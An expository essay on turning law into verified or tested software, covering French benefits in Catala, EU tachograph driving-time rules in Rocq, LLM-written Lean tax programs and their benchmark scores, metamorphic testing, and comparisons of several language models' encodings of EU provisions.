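Two Java programs written independently could both calculate 31 January plus one month as 28 February because they use the same date library. Differential testing would find no difference between them, so nobody would notice that the library's rounding method had determined the answer to a legal question. Comparing the two rounding methods exposes this only because the researchers already knew that rounding was a problem.

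Two programs can agree on a wrong result whenever both rest on the same misreading of the law. If the Catala team had also overlooked article L755-12, the two family benefits programs would have agreed on the wrong amount for overseas families. CUTECat would not have caught the error, because an exception missing from the code leaves no branch to test. People who work separately may still misread the same difficult passage, and so may language models. Merigoux (2022) argues in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that the programmer is responsible for capturing the letter and intent of the law, since the machine cannot reason about law.

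### Catala and the French state

By 2021 the DGFiP had formally approved gradually replacing its old compiler with Mlang, and Mlang's developers expected it to process all French income tax returns within a few years. But Mlang runs the DGFiP's existing M rules, so approving it did not mean adopting Catala.

In June 2026 the French state's public code registry still listed CatalaLang's *catala-dsfr*, a web prototype that uses Catala programs to generate explanations of individual results. It has a demonstration page on a government website, but its developers had last updated the code in June 2024. A prototype like this can show applicants how a calculation works, but it does not determine what CNAF pays them.

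## European driving-time rules in a proof assistant

The F* proofs for Catala covered one step of a compiler and a date library. Joost Joosten and colleagues at the University of Barcelona wanted to go further by rewriting the EU's rules on lorry drivers' hours as a formal specification and proving that the software that checks drivers' compliance follows it. Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018), in *When logic lays down the law*, began by rewriting parts of the rules in logic and listing what a law needs for computers to apply it.

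Regulation (EC) No 561/2006 limits driving time and requires breaks and rest, mainly for road safety. A device in the cab called a tachograph records what the driver does, and Regulation (EU) 2016/799 specifies how it must do so. That regulation covers the first "smart" tachographs, which newly registered vehicles had to carry from June 2019, according to the European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023).

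Police officers at the roadside load the record into a program, and its verdict can lead to an instant fine or sometimes to prison. *The Second Order Traffic Fine* (de Almeida Borges, Conejero Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) reports that many of these verdicts are wrong but gives no figure. The University of Barcelona points out that outsiders cannot check the software that generates the records because it is proprietary. Several of the researchers also worked for a company, Formal Vindications, and may have had a commercial interest in verified software.

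### From seconds to minutes

A tachograph registers activity second by second, but Regulation 561/2006 works in minutes, so each minute must be labelled as either driving, work, availability or rest. Early digital tachographs labelled a whole minute as driving if the vehicle moved for more than five seconds of it. A driver could drive for one minute and one second and be recorded as driving for two minutes, as Transport Engineer's *Every second counts* explains. This inflated the recorded driving time of parcel vans and other vehicles that stop and start all day.

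Regulation 2016/799 has a milder rule, in two requirements. Requirement 52 labels each minute with "the longest continuous activity within the minute", or with the latest of the tied activities if there is a tie. Requirement 51 overrides this for any minute between two driving minutes, which counts as driving whatever the driver did in it.

In this example, a driver moves a lorry for 30 seconds, rests for a minute, moves it for another 31 seconds and then rests again. The table compares clock A with clock B, which starts each minute one second later.

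| Minute | Clock A | Label | Clock B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 s rest, 30 s driving | Driving (tie) | 29 s rest, 30 s driving, 1 s rest | Driving |
| 2 | 60 s rest | Driving (requirement 51) | 59 s rest, 1 s driving | Rest |
| 3 | 31 s driving, 29 s rest | Driving | 30 s driving, 30 s rest | Rest (tie) |
| Recorded driving | | 3 minutes | | 1 minute |

The lorry moved for 61 seconds in both cases. The approval rules allow a tachograph's clock to drift by up to two seconds a day, so two approved devices could easily disagree in this way.

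The differences can add up to hours. Suppose a lorry driver alternates 25 seconds of driving with 35 seconds of rest for five hours, driving for two hours and five minutes in total. If each rest falls within a single calendar minute, rest is always the longest continuous activity, and the record shows five hours of rest. If the start of a new minute splits each rest into pieces of 17 and 18 seconds, driving is the longest, and the record shows five hours of driving, which is illegal because drivers must take a break after four and a half hours.

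Shifting the clock by 27 seconds is enough to turn one record into the other, and such a shift could occur in practice. The regulation requires tachographs to use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which includes leap seconds, extra seconds occasionally added to keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation. Joosten and Montoya García (2024) report in *Le Nozze di Giustizia* that all tachographs at the time ignored leap seconds and therefore differed from UTC by 27 seconds. They acknowledge that the similar five-hour pattern they describe is artificial, but also cite a difference of around 8% in real recorded driving times.

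The devices were at fault for ignoring leap seconds, since the law requires UTC. But a device with a perfect clock would still label minutes in this erratic way, because requirements 51 and 52 prescribe it. In *To drive or not to drive*, Fernández-Duque, Joosten and colleagues (2021) concluded that of two almost identical driving patterns, one can be classed as lawful and the other as unlawful. A better encoding of the rules cannot fix this problem.

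### Article 6.1 as a formula

Article 6.1 of Regulation 561/2006 limits daily driving time to nine hours, but allows up to ten hours twice a week. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, wrote this as a short true-or-false function in Gallina, the specification language of the proof assistant Rocq. In logical notation, it amounts to:

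complies(w) ↔ (weekly(w) → (longest(w) ≤ 10 ∧ extended(w) ≤ 2))

Here w lists a driver's daily driving times for one week, longest(w) is the longest of them, and extended(w) is how many of them exceed 9 hours. A week of 9, 10, 8, 10 and 9 hours passes, and a week with three ten-hour days fails.

The formula's result also depends on definitions outside it. One, weekly(w), tests whether w is a proper weekly record. If it isn't, the "if" part is false and the function returns "true", so a garbled record counts as compliant unless another check rejects it. Guintchev and colleagues also measure time in whole hours to keep the example simple, though they note that minutes would make more sense. A program that rounds down would store nine and a half hours of driving in a day as 9, and that day would not count as one of the driver's two extensions.

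Whoever formalizes the rule must also decide which days belong in w. The regulation defines a week as running from 00.00 on Monday to 24.00 on Sunday. If a driver has already driven for ten hours twice in a week, and then drives another ten hours from Sunday evening into Monday morning, the third long shift is illegal if it belongs to the old week and may be legal if it belongs to the new one. Article 6.1 doesn't specify which week the shift belongs to. Joosten and Montoya García found that programs for reading tachograph data assign such shifts to weeks differently and so "implement different laws". Some can assign the shift to whichever week gives the smaller fine. Even if each program were proved to meet its own specification, the driver's fine would still depend on which program the police used.

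### Weekly rest and debts that never end

Under Article 8.9 of the regulation, a weekly rest period that falls in two weeks may count in either, but not both. Article 8.6 requires at least two weekly rests in any two consecutive weeks. One must be a regular rest of at least 45 hours, and the other may be a reduced rest of at least 24 hours. The driver must make up the hours missing from a reduced rest in one block before the end of the third week after it.

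De Almeida Borges and colleagues describe a driver who takes five weekly rests in six weeks. Four of them last 68 hours and run from one week into the next, and the fifth lasts 45 hours. The total is 317 hours, 47 more than six regular rests require. The driver has still broken the law, because each rest can count toward only one week. Dividing a long rest in two would not help, because 68 hours is one hour short of a regular rest plus a reduced one.

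More strangely, the rule on making up missing hours can be impossible to satisfy. In another of their examples, a driver's weekly rests over six weeks last 44, 45, 45, 45, 24 and 45 hours. The hour missing from week 1 has to come out of the rest in week 2, 3 or 4, and whichever week supplies it drops to 44 hours and becomes a reduced week. Two reduced weeks in a row are illegal, which rules out week 2, because it follows week 1, and week 4, because it comes just before the 24-hour rest. Week 3 can supply the hour, but is then an hour short and needs one from week 4, 5 or 6. None of these can legally supply it, because week 4 is next to week 3, week 5 is already at the minimum, and week 6 is next to week 5.

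The six weeks are therefore illegal. Without either the first week or the last, the remaining five could be legal, provided the driver made up the missing time later. Inserting more 45-hour weeks in the middle can separate the first and last weeks by any length of time, so whether a driver is complying this month may depend on an hour of rest from last year.

This means that checking whether a record is legal takes a lot of computation. Müller and Joosten (2023) note in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* that a two-month record contains 87,840 minutes, and they look for one efficient algorithm that could check any record against any law of this type. An obvious candidate for expressing such laws is linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events with operators such as "next" and "until" and has fast checking methods. But de Almeida Borges and colleagues proved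 that, with time measured in hours, any formula for Article 8.6 in this logic would need at least 20 "untils" nested inside one another. With time measured in minutes, the number could rise to about 1,200. A richer logic can express the article more naturally, but the general method for checking records against it is far too slow in the worst case.

They proposed a simpler law. Drivers would still need two weekly rests in every two weeks, at least one of them regular, but a minimum of 180 hours of weekly rest in any four consecutive weeks would replace the rules on making up hours. The driver in the example would break this law in the first four weeks, because those rests add up to 179 hours. The average of 45 hours a week stays the same, but the two laws are not equivalent, so a programmer could not simply substitute the easier rule. For example, rests of 44, 45, 45, 45, 45 and 46 hours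 are legal now, because week 3 can make up for week 1, and week 6 for week 3, but they would be illegal under the proposal.

### What FV Time proves

The group also produced FV Time, a verified library that converts between UTC dates and timestamps (counts of seconds from a fixed starting point). Unlike most time software, it includes leap seconds. De Almeida Borges, González Bedmar and colleagues (2024) presented the library in *UTC time, formally verified* at a conference on machine-checked proofs. Rocq's package index lists a version for recent releases of the proof assistant.

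Borges, Casals and colleagues explain in *FVTime* that they first wrote definitions that were easy to understand but slow to run. They then wrote faster versions and proved that the same properties held for those. This approach is sensible because a person checking whether the library's calendar matches the real one can read the simple definitions and rely on the proof assistant to check the fast code.

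As with the French rules on dates, the proofs leave some choices open. Since a minute of UTC can have 59, 60 or 61 seconds, adding a minute can mean moving to the same second of the next minute or adding a fixed number of seconds. FV Time has separate operations for conventional calendar shifts and for additions that follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. The programmer has to know which one a law requires.

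A tachograph that used FV Time correctly would not have been off by 27 seconds, but it would still count 61 seconds of driving as either one minute or three, depending on when the driver started.

### Faithful to the text, contrary to its purpose

Joosten and Montoya García give an example in which the software works correctly. A driver drives for one minute, stops for two and drives for one more, and does this 135 times in a row. Requirement 51 does not apply to the stops, because each minute of rest is next to another. The record shows 270 minutes of driving, exactly the four and a half hours that Article 7 allows before a break. By then the driver has spent nine hours in the cab and is probably exhausted.

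A program that accepts this record is correct, as are the encoding of Article 7 and the proof that the program follows it. Yet accepting the record defeats the purpose of the regulation, which is to keep tired drivers off the road. Going back to the statute only confirms the result, whereas in Colorado the software had departed from the law and someone could use the statute to fix it.

Guintchev and colleagues argue that programmers should not use common sense to decide what a law means, even when everyone would agree on the answer. If timekeepers ever removed a second from the end of a Sunday, the moment 24.00 would not occur that day, and on a very literal reading the week would go on until the following Sunday. (As of April 2022, they had never removed a second.) Nobody could want a 14-day week, but Guintchev and colleagues maintain that "it is not to the coder to conclude this". Programmers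 have no authority to interpret the law and seldom publish their reasons, and many work for private suppliers. If an agency can't justify the reading built into its software, its decisions may be arbitrary, and it may be liable for them.

Courts have the authority to decide how the rules should be read, and disputes over driving times have already reached judges in Spain, France and Germany. But a court acts only after someone has challenged a fine, and a driver who does so has to guess how the program reached its result. A regulator could act sooner by issuing a formal specification along with the law, so that every supplier had to implement the same reading. Guintchev and colleagues see the appeal of a formal specification but point out that most citizens and officials couldn't read it, and they recommend neither course.

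The answer should probably depend on the fault. The Sunday shift needs one rule for everybody, which the regulator can set. Until it does, programmers should at least disclose their choice, much as Lawsky recommends for conflicts in tax law. The nine-hour pattern needs an amendment, because a programmer who quietly closed the loophole would expose drivers to fines for something the text permits, and people are entitled to foresee the legal consequences of what they do.

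### Testing the law before it applies

Formal methods can also help to find such faults while a law is still a draft. Drafters can state a property that the rules should have and look for a counterexample, which tests the rules themselves rather than a program's compliance with them. The driving-time rules fail two reasonable tests of this kind, because a small shift of the clock can change the verdict and events in the distant past can determine whether this week's driving is legal.

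Another natural requirement is that more rest should never make a driver less compliant. If r and s are two records, and r ≤ s means that s is the same as r except that some driving or work has become rest, the property is:

For all records r and s: (legal(r) ∧ r ≤ s) → legal(s)

Extra rest can make a driver's legal record illegal. For example, a driver rests for 45 hours from 01.00 on Saturday to 22.00 on Sunday, loads a lorry for four hours, and rests for another 45 hours from 02.00 on Monday to 23.00 on Tuesday. Each week has its own regular rest. If the driver rests instead of loading the lorry, the record has one unbroken rest of 94 hours that falls in two weeks, and under Article 8.9 it may count in only one of them. The record is then illegal if the driver takes no other weekly rest in that fortnight.

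This assumes that an unbroken rest is a single rest period. The formalization by de Almeida Borges and colleagues allows one rest period to begin the moment another ends, so the driver could split the 94 hours into two regular rests and comply with the law. The articles quoted here don't settle which reading is right, but a drafter who had run this test could have added a sentence specifying it.

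Rohan Padhye's work on the US tax code shows what similar tests might offer drafters. In *AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods* (2024), he had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, work directly from the text of section 63, without an encoding. When asked whether taxable income could be negative, the model gave the example of a married couple with an income of $20,000 in 2018. Their basic standard deduction was $24,000, so a mechanical reading gives a taxable income of −$4,000 or lower. Padhye, who is not a lawyer, knew of no provision that prevents this. The negative result may well be harmless, but a drafter would want to know about it.

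He also deleted a condition from the extra deduction for a spouse of 65 or over and asked for a case in which the original and shortened rules give different results, much as one might break a verified program to check that the verifier rejects it. The model produced a case about Ellie and Frank, who file separately. Frank is 66 and has his own income, so the deleted condition had been blocking the deduction. A drafter can see from this case what the condition is for, but the model's explanation wrongly gave the deduction to Frank. The provision gives it to the taxpayer whose spouse is 65 or over, here Ellie.

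These were tests by a language model, not proofs. Even if the model had found no couple with a negative taxable income, one might still have existed. If a solver had searched a formal version of section 63 and returned unsat, that would have ruled out such a couple, but only under the formal version.

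## US tax forms translated into Lean by language models

Padhye had a language model reason directly from the text of a statute. In October 2026, Han and colleagues had models write a tax program from the forms and instructions that tax authorities publish for ordinary taxpayers.

A tax form is easier to translate than a statute because it is already close to a program. Its lines are numbered, and the instructions show how to calculate each line from earlier ones. The officials who designed the form have also brought together the statute's scattered provisions and settled at least some of its ambiguities. But a form has less legal authority than the statute, and a program that matches the form will repeat any mistakes the officials made.

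### One function for each cell

The method, Law and Order, first extracts every cell (a line or box) from the form and creates an empty Lean function for each one that needs a calculation. A language model then uses the form and the instructions to fill in the functions. Since every function comes from one identifiable cell, the program has the kind of layout that Bench-Capon and Coenen recommended.

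The system then runs the program on worked returns, which give the correct value of each cell as well as the final tax. These returns come from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program written by people, and there are at most two for each form. If a value is wrong, the system finds the first wrong cell and prompts the model to rewrite only that cell's function. Starting with the first wrong cell makes sense because an error on one line spreads to every line that depends on it, and some cells come at the end of a chain of 30 calculations. The cycle can repeat up to 20 times.

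The resulting program has more than 10,000 lines and covers 26 federal and state forms. Han and colleagues then stopped changing it and tested it on returns from a separate collection. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) describes this collection as 51 invented cases that specialists at Column Tax, a tax software company, wrote by hand and checked with the company's program. Han and colleagues describe the specialists as certified public accountants.

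The table shows the percentage of returns for the 2025 tax year in which every checked line was correct. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates the return itself | 38% | 40% | 6% |
| Model calculates the return with web search | 66% | 64% | Not reported |
| Model writes a program in one pass | 95% | 52.5% | 62.5% |
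| Model writes a program and debugs it | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Law and Order | 100% | 85% | 85% |

The fourth row shows ordinary self-debugging, in which the model receives its program's results on the worked returns and revises the program, but the feedback doesn't identify which cell went wrong first. This method did as well as Law and Order with GPT-6 and better with the other two models.

Law and Order helped most with an older model, GPT-5.5, which scored 17.5% in one pass, 37.5% with self-debugging and 95% with the new method. But on forms for the 2024 tax year, self-debugging scored 72.5% and Law and Order only 35.3%, mainly because one faulty function for calculating the refund line made every return with a refund wrong. GPT-6 got all the 2024 returns right in one pass, and self-debugging then lowered its score to 86.3%. These results are good evidence for having a model write a program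 and test it, but much weaker evidence for repairing the program cell by cell.

Models do badly when they calculate returns themselves partly because the scoring allows no error. The IRS requires anyone with taxable income under $100,000 to look up the tax in a printed table, which has steps of $50 over most of its range. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, the table gives $2,792, whereas applying the tax rates directly gives $2,789. Bock and colleagues found that models often used the rates, and a return that was off by $3 counted as wrong. The best model they tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns right, or 52% if errors of up to $5 a line were allowed.

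### 40, 50 or 51 returns

Han and colleagues report testing on 51 returns, but only the 2024 results fit that number. The 2025 results include a score of 95%, but 48 correct returns out of 51 would give 94.1% and 49 would give 96.1%. The 2025 scores for programs fit a total of 40 returns, of which 95% is 38. The scores for models that calculated returns themselves fit a total of 50, of which 66% is 33.

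The paper's main comparison, 66% against 100%, therefore seems to be between 33 out of 50 returns and 40 out of 40. If GPT-6's program had been tested on ten more returns and failed them all, its score would still be higher, at 40 out of 50, or 80%.

The test was also slightly less independent because the prompt for repairing a cell includes a hint about rounding. According to the prompt, the reference program often rounds to whole dollars only when the function `isTaxCalcBenchInput` recognises a test return. The prompt contains no answers, but the hint could matter because a one-dollar difference fails a return. The hint can't explain GPT-6's perfect one-pass score on the 2024 forms, because the model had not yet received a repair prompt.

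### What Lean proved

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and Law and Order uses it mainly to write and run programs. Han and colleagues say that Python or C++ would also work. Lean checks that a function returns a number where the form needs one, but not that it is the number the instructions require. In the paper, verifying the program usually means comparing its output with worked returns.

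In a separate experiment, the team picked 50 cells at random and had Claude Code, a programming agent, compare Opus 5.5's function for each cell with the one in a reference program. For 43 cells, the agent proved that the two functions always give the same result. Most of these proofs were short, and in one published example the two functions differ only in the name of a variable.

The agent found a counterexample for each of the other seven cells. Six of them revealed mistakes by Opus 5.5. On the Virginia form, its function looked for an entry labelled "SpouseDOB", but the label in the data was "SpouseDOB:", with a colon. The function therefore did not count a spouse born in 1956 as 65 or over, and the couple lost an exemption. The seventh revealed a mistake in the reference program, which used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

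The proofs found six faulty functions out of 50, or 12%, whereas only 2.4% of cell values were wrong when Opus 5.5's program from Law and Order ran on the 2025 test returns. The higher rate is unsurprising because the proofs covered every possible input. However, the sample of 50 is small and included cells from state forms that the test returns may never use.

All these theorems compare one encoding with another, not with the tax instructions. If Opus 5.5 had also used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers, the agent could have proved the two functions equal.

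### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose that a program gets a fraction p of all returns wrong, and that the test returns are a random sample. The chance that it passes 51 tests in a row is:

(1 − p)⁵¹

If 51 returns all pass, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 5.7%. With 40 returns, the limit is 7.2%.

A program that gets one return in 1,000 wrong would pass all 51 tests about 95% of the time. Ruling out an error rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 test returns without a failure. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 72 million Americans prepared their taxes without professional help in 2020. If they had all used such a program, about 72,000 returns would have been wrong.

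Even this calculation is too generous if the program will be used on different kinds of returns from those in the test. Bock and colleagues did not choose the test returns at random, and they describe them as fairly simple. The collection they published has only federal returns, although Han and colleagues describe it as including state returns too. The filing statuses that Bock and colleagues list are single, married filing jointly and head of household, so a mistake affecting only married people who file separately could easily go undetected.

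Han and colleagues also measured how much of the program the tests used. The 51 returns for 2024 reached 98.6% of the cells but only 73.1% of the branches, the paths a program can take at each "if". The worked returns used for repairs reached 44%. A perfect score on the test returns gives no evidence about the roughly 27% of branches they did not reach.

### The cap on state and local taxes

One of the functions that Han and colleagues print shows how such an error could hide. Americans who itemize their deductions can deduct state and local taxes from their income, up to a cap. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 1040)*, the cap for 2025 is $40,000. It is lower for people with incomes over $500,000, but never less than $10,000. Thomson Reuters gives the rate of reduction as 30% of the income above $500,000. For income x, the cap is:

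cap(x) = max(10,000, 40,000 − 0.3 × max(0, x − 500,000))

Here "max" means the larger of the two amounts. Now suppose that a model leaves out the $10,000 minimum:

| Income | Correct cap | Cap without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $550,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| $600,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $650,000 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |

The two versions agree for incomes up to $600,000, so only a test above that amount can find the error. The deduction is the smaller of the cap and the taxes paid. Someone with an income of $650,000 who paid $30,000 in state taxes should deduct $10,000, but the faulty program would calculate a deduction of minus $5,000, making their taxable income $15,000 too high.

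For married people filing separately, all the dollar amounts are half as large, and the minimum takes effect at $300,000. A program could apply the minimum correctly to everyone else but omit it for them. Finding that error would require testing a separate return with an income above $300,000.

The function that Han and colleagues print includes both minimums, but it bases the reduction on ordinary adjusted gross income, whereas the instructions use *modified* adjusted gross income. A comment in the code describes the two as approximately equal. They are equal for most people, but the IRS worksheet, as summarised by the tax software company OLT, adds back certain excluded income from Puerto Rico and abroad. Someone with an adjusted gross income of $450,000 who has also excluded $100,000 of foreign earnings has a modified income of $550,000. Their cap should be $25,000, but the function gives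 $40,000.

The official instructions for this calculation have also contained an error. In *Changes to the State and Local Tax Deduction Worksheet*, the IRS announced a correction to the 2025 worksheet for Form 1041, the return for estates and trusts. The original worksheet could give the wrong deduction for some filers with incomes over $500,000.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

More tests would help, but each one needs a correct answer, and Bock and colleagues point out that the tax authorities do not publish an answer key. The researchers who re-encoded French taxes could compare their results with the state's. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used another approach, metamorphic testing, which checks how the results for similar taxpayers should be related. For example, blind people get a larger standard deduction, so a blind taxpayer should never owe more than a sighted one in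 otherwise identical circumstances:

For all taxpayers x and y: (same(x, y) ∧ blind(x) ∧ ¬blind(y)) → tax(x) ≤ tax(y)

Here same(x, y) means that x and y are alike in everything except blindness. A program that breaks this rule has a bug, even if nobody knows what either person should pay.

With help from legal and tax experts, the team wrote 16 such rules for the 2020 tax year. They then tested several years' versions of OpenTaxSolver on tens of thousands of randomly generated taxpayers. The 2020 version gave the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes, to married people filing separately, who were not eligible that year. It also failed to apply the credit's income limit. One of the faults disappeared in the 2021 version only because the law had changed.

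OpenTaxSolver is also the source of the worked returns that Law and Order uses for repairs. If one of those returns contained a mistake like these, the system would treat a correct function as faulty and have the model rewrite it until the function reproduced the mistake. The error in the reference program makes this a realistic concern, although the bugs from 2020 may have been fixed long ago.

Comparing taxpayers in pairs misses some large errors. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single person with a taxable income of $20,000. The first $11,600 is taxed at 10% and the rest at 12%, for a total of $2,168. A faulty program that applies 12% to the whole income gives $2,400, but it still satisfies the rule that people with higher incomes never owe less.

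Their solution is to compare how fast the tax rises over two income ranges. Between $5,000 and $11,600, the correct tax rises by 10 cents for each extra dollar of income. Between $5,000 and $20,000, it rises by about 11.1 cents on average. The faulty program gives 12 cents for both ranges, so it fails a test that requires the second rate to be higher. A language model reads the tax documents and chooses incomes on both sides of each threshold.

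Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues also try to state this idea as a formula, but the formula has a bug. It requires the difference between two rates of increase to be less than 0.12, which they say rules out flat-rate programs. But a flat rate makes the two rates equal, so their difference is zero, and a solver given this formula would have approved the faulty program.

Another of their tests checks that a result stops changing once it reaches a limit. It would catch the missing minimum in the cap on state and local taxes. At incomes of $600,000, $650,000 and $700,000, the cap should stay the same, but in the faulty program it falls by $15,000 at each step. The tester does not have to calculate anyone's tax but must know that there is a minimum and at what income it takes effect.

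### From forms to statutes

Researchers have tested language models on statutes for longer than on forms, most often with a dataset called SARA. It contains 376 invented cases and nine sections of the US tax code, which SARA's creators edited to be self-contained and unambiguous. In 276 cases the answer is yes or no, and in the other 100 it is the amount of tax someone owes. People translated all the sections and cases into Prolog by hand, and that program solves every case.

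Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tried several methods on the 100 cases that ask for an amount. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Model translates the statute and the facts into Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Model translates only the facts and uses the handmade statute | 86 | 9 | 5 |

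In the third row, the model also received handmade translations of the five most similar cases. Another model, o3, got 75 answers right when it translated everything into Prolog and 56 when it answered directly. Both models did best when people had already encoded the statute.

When a model writes Prolog, some of its mistakes crash the program. This is useful because a taxpayer who gets no answer can go to an accountant. Jurayj and colleagues estimated the average cost of each system's failures, counting $270 for no answer (the average cost of filing taxes), the full amount of any overpayment, and a 20% penalty on large underpayments. GPT-5's failures cost about $299 per case when it answered directly, which is more than sending everyone to an accountant, although the margin of error is wide. They cost $123 when it wrote all the Prolog and $16 when it used a statute translated by hand. The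 estimate counts smaller underpayments, such as one of $4,000, as costing nothing, so it understates the cost of some wrong answers.

They also accepted answers only when two methods agreed. GPT-4.1's direct answer matched its answer using the handmade statute in 47 of 100 cases, and all 47 were right. By the same calculation as for the tax forms, the true error rate for such answers could still be about 6%. The other 53 cases would go to an accountant.

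*DeonticBench* requires a model that uses Prolog to encode the relevant rules for each task, rather than start from a statute already encoded by hand. Its 6,232 tasks include the SARA cases as well as questions about airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. On 35 of the hardest SARA calculations, o3 had the best score, 44.4%, and GPT-5.2 reached 27.6%. The researchers chose these cases because they were hard, so the scores are weak evidence of how models would do on ordinary ones. All the models are also older than GPT-6, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between statutes and forms is due to the texts and how much to the models.

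The dataset includes a reference program for every task, but these programs are less reliable than SARA's handmade ones. Language models wrote them, and the team kept a program if it ran and gave the known answer. People checked only a sample. More than 5,000 of the tasks are yes-or-no questions about housing law, which a program that encodes the statute wrongly still has a good chance of answering correctly. Some of the reference programs therefore probably contain wrong rules.

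A model can also improve its tests along with its programs. *CoCoEvo* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) developed this method for ordinary programming. The model writes several programs and a set of tests from the same description, then combines and alters the better programs while adding new tests. *Co-Evolution for Logic* (O'Neill and Ma, 2026) adapted the method to translation into formal logic and added a step that repairs syntax errors. This version, CoCoEvo++, scored 57.7% on SARA, compared with 49.3% for a single attempt. The gain was larger on FOLIO, a set of general logic problems, where the score rose from 39.3% to 58.4%.

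The original method needs no worked answers, which makes it attractive for statutes because few worked answers exist for them. But a model can misread the law and repeat the same mistake in both the program and its tests.

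## Ten EU provisions encoded by nine language models

One way to catch a model's misreadings is to have other models encode the same law and look for cases where the encodings give different answers. Amazon's automated reasoning checks similarly compare multiple translations of the same text. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) applied the method to ten provisions of EU law, using nine models. The provisions include four articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Markets Act's rule for designating large platforms as "gatekeepers", and the AI Act's list of banned practices. Each provision leads to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a practice is prohibited.

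When two models' encodings disagree, either at least one is wrong or the law allows both readings. No model's encoding has official authority, so a lawyer has to decide which is the case.

### Two readings of one rule

Vernie and Grabmair explain their method with an invented rule. It lets an organisation keep personal data if it has a legal basis for processing the data and no ground for deletion applies. The rule lists two grounds for deletion, an expired retention period and an erasure request from the person, but puts neither "and" nor "or" between them. Encoding A treats either ground as enough for deletion, and encoding B requires both.

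Each encoding is a tree. The decision is at the top, the conditions branch out below it, and each branching point has an operator such as "and" or "or". Models word their conditions differently, so a language model first matches the ones that mean the same thing. The most detailed conditions that both trees share then become the vocabulary for the comparison. In this example, b means that there is a legal basis, p that the period has expired, and e that the person has requested erasure:

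A: keep ↔ b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)

B: keep ↔ b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)

Without a legal basis, both encodings answer no. With one, they give these results:

| Period expired? | Erasure requested? | A: may keep? | B: may keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

A solver finds the two middle rows by searching for facts on which A and B differ. Suppose it first finds a case with a legal basis, an expired period and no request. It then checks whether it can drop any of these facts and still guarantee that A and B differ. It can't, because changing any one fact makes them agree. The solver records this minimal set, excludes it and searches again, which produces the row with a request but no expired period. A third search returns unsat, so the list is complete.

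Finally, a language model turns selected edge cases into stories. In the story for this example, a hospital holds a patient's treatment records on a statutory basis. The retention period ended last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. A lawyer can decide, without reading either formula, whether the hospital may keep the records.

Encoding B also lists two channels for requesting erasure that A does not mention, and the comparison ignores them. Coverage is Vernie and Grabmair's measure of how much of two trees a comparison includes. This comparison includes all five of A's nodes and five of B's seven, so its coverage is the geometric mean of the two shares, √(1 × 5/7), or about 0.85. If B accepted requests only by letter or web form, the two encodings could treat a phone request differently, but the solver would not find that case.

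### Similar trees, different decisions

Nine encodings of each provision make 36 pairs, or 360 across the ten provisions. When two trees had little in common, the solver rarely found a disagreement because there was little to compare. Of the pairs with coverage below 0.2, 97% gave identical decisions. Vernie and Grabmair therefore excluded pairs with coverage below 0.4. About half of the remaining 304 pairs disagreed on at least one case.

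Pairs of encodings that shared more of their structure were not more likely to agree. In the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage, 58% disagreed. The correlation between coverage and the number of edge cases was only 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Coverage counts shared conditions but ignores the operators that connect them. Encodings A and B, for example, share nearly everything but disagree because of one "and". A reviewer who checks only that an encoding contains the right conditions can therefore miss an error in how they are connected.

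The number of edge cases per disagreeing pair ranged from 1 to 58,283. These counts are a poor guide to how much a disagreement matters, since one edge case can describe a common situation and thousands can be variants of a rare one. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other model in 71% of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5 in 32%. These rates don't rank the models by accuracy, because a model that alone read a clause correctly would disagree with all the others.

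To get a list that lawyers could read, the researchers grouped edge cases with the same cause and kept the simplest from each group, up to 25 per provision. That left 148 stories.

### Race, biometrics and the police

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals by race, among other characteristics. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

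In one of the stories, a company called SecureBio sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their facial geometry. Nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. The system is illegal under the encodings by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3, but legal under those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5. The encoding by the ninth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, does not settle the question because its tree does not contain the relevant choice.

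The models that allow the system treat law enforcement as an exemption in its own right. The others also require lawfully acquired data. If l stands for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data and c for categorising data in law enforcement, the two versions are roughly:

Legal: exempt ↔ l ∨ c

Illegal: exempt ↔ l ∧ c

Legal commentators also disagree about this sentence. Vernie and Grabmair, who take no side, report that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exemption, while civil society groups argue for a narrower reading.

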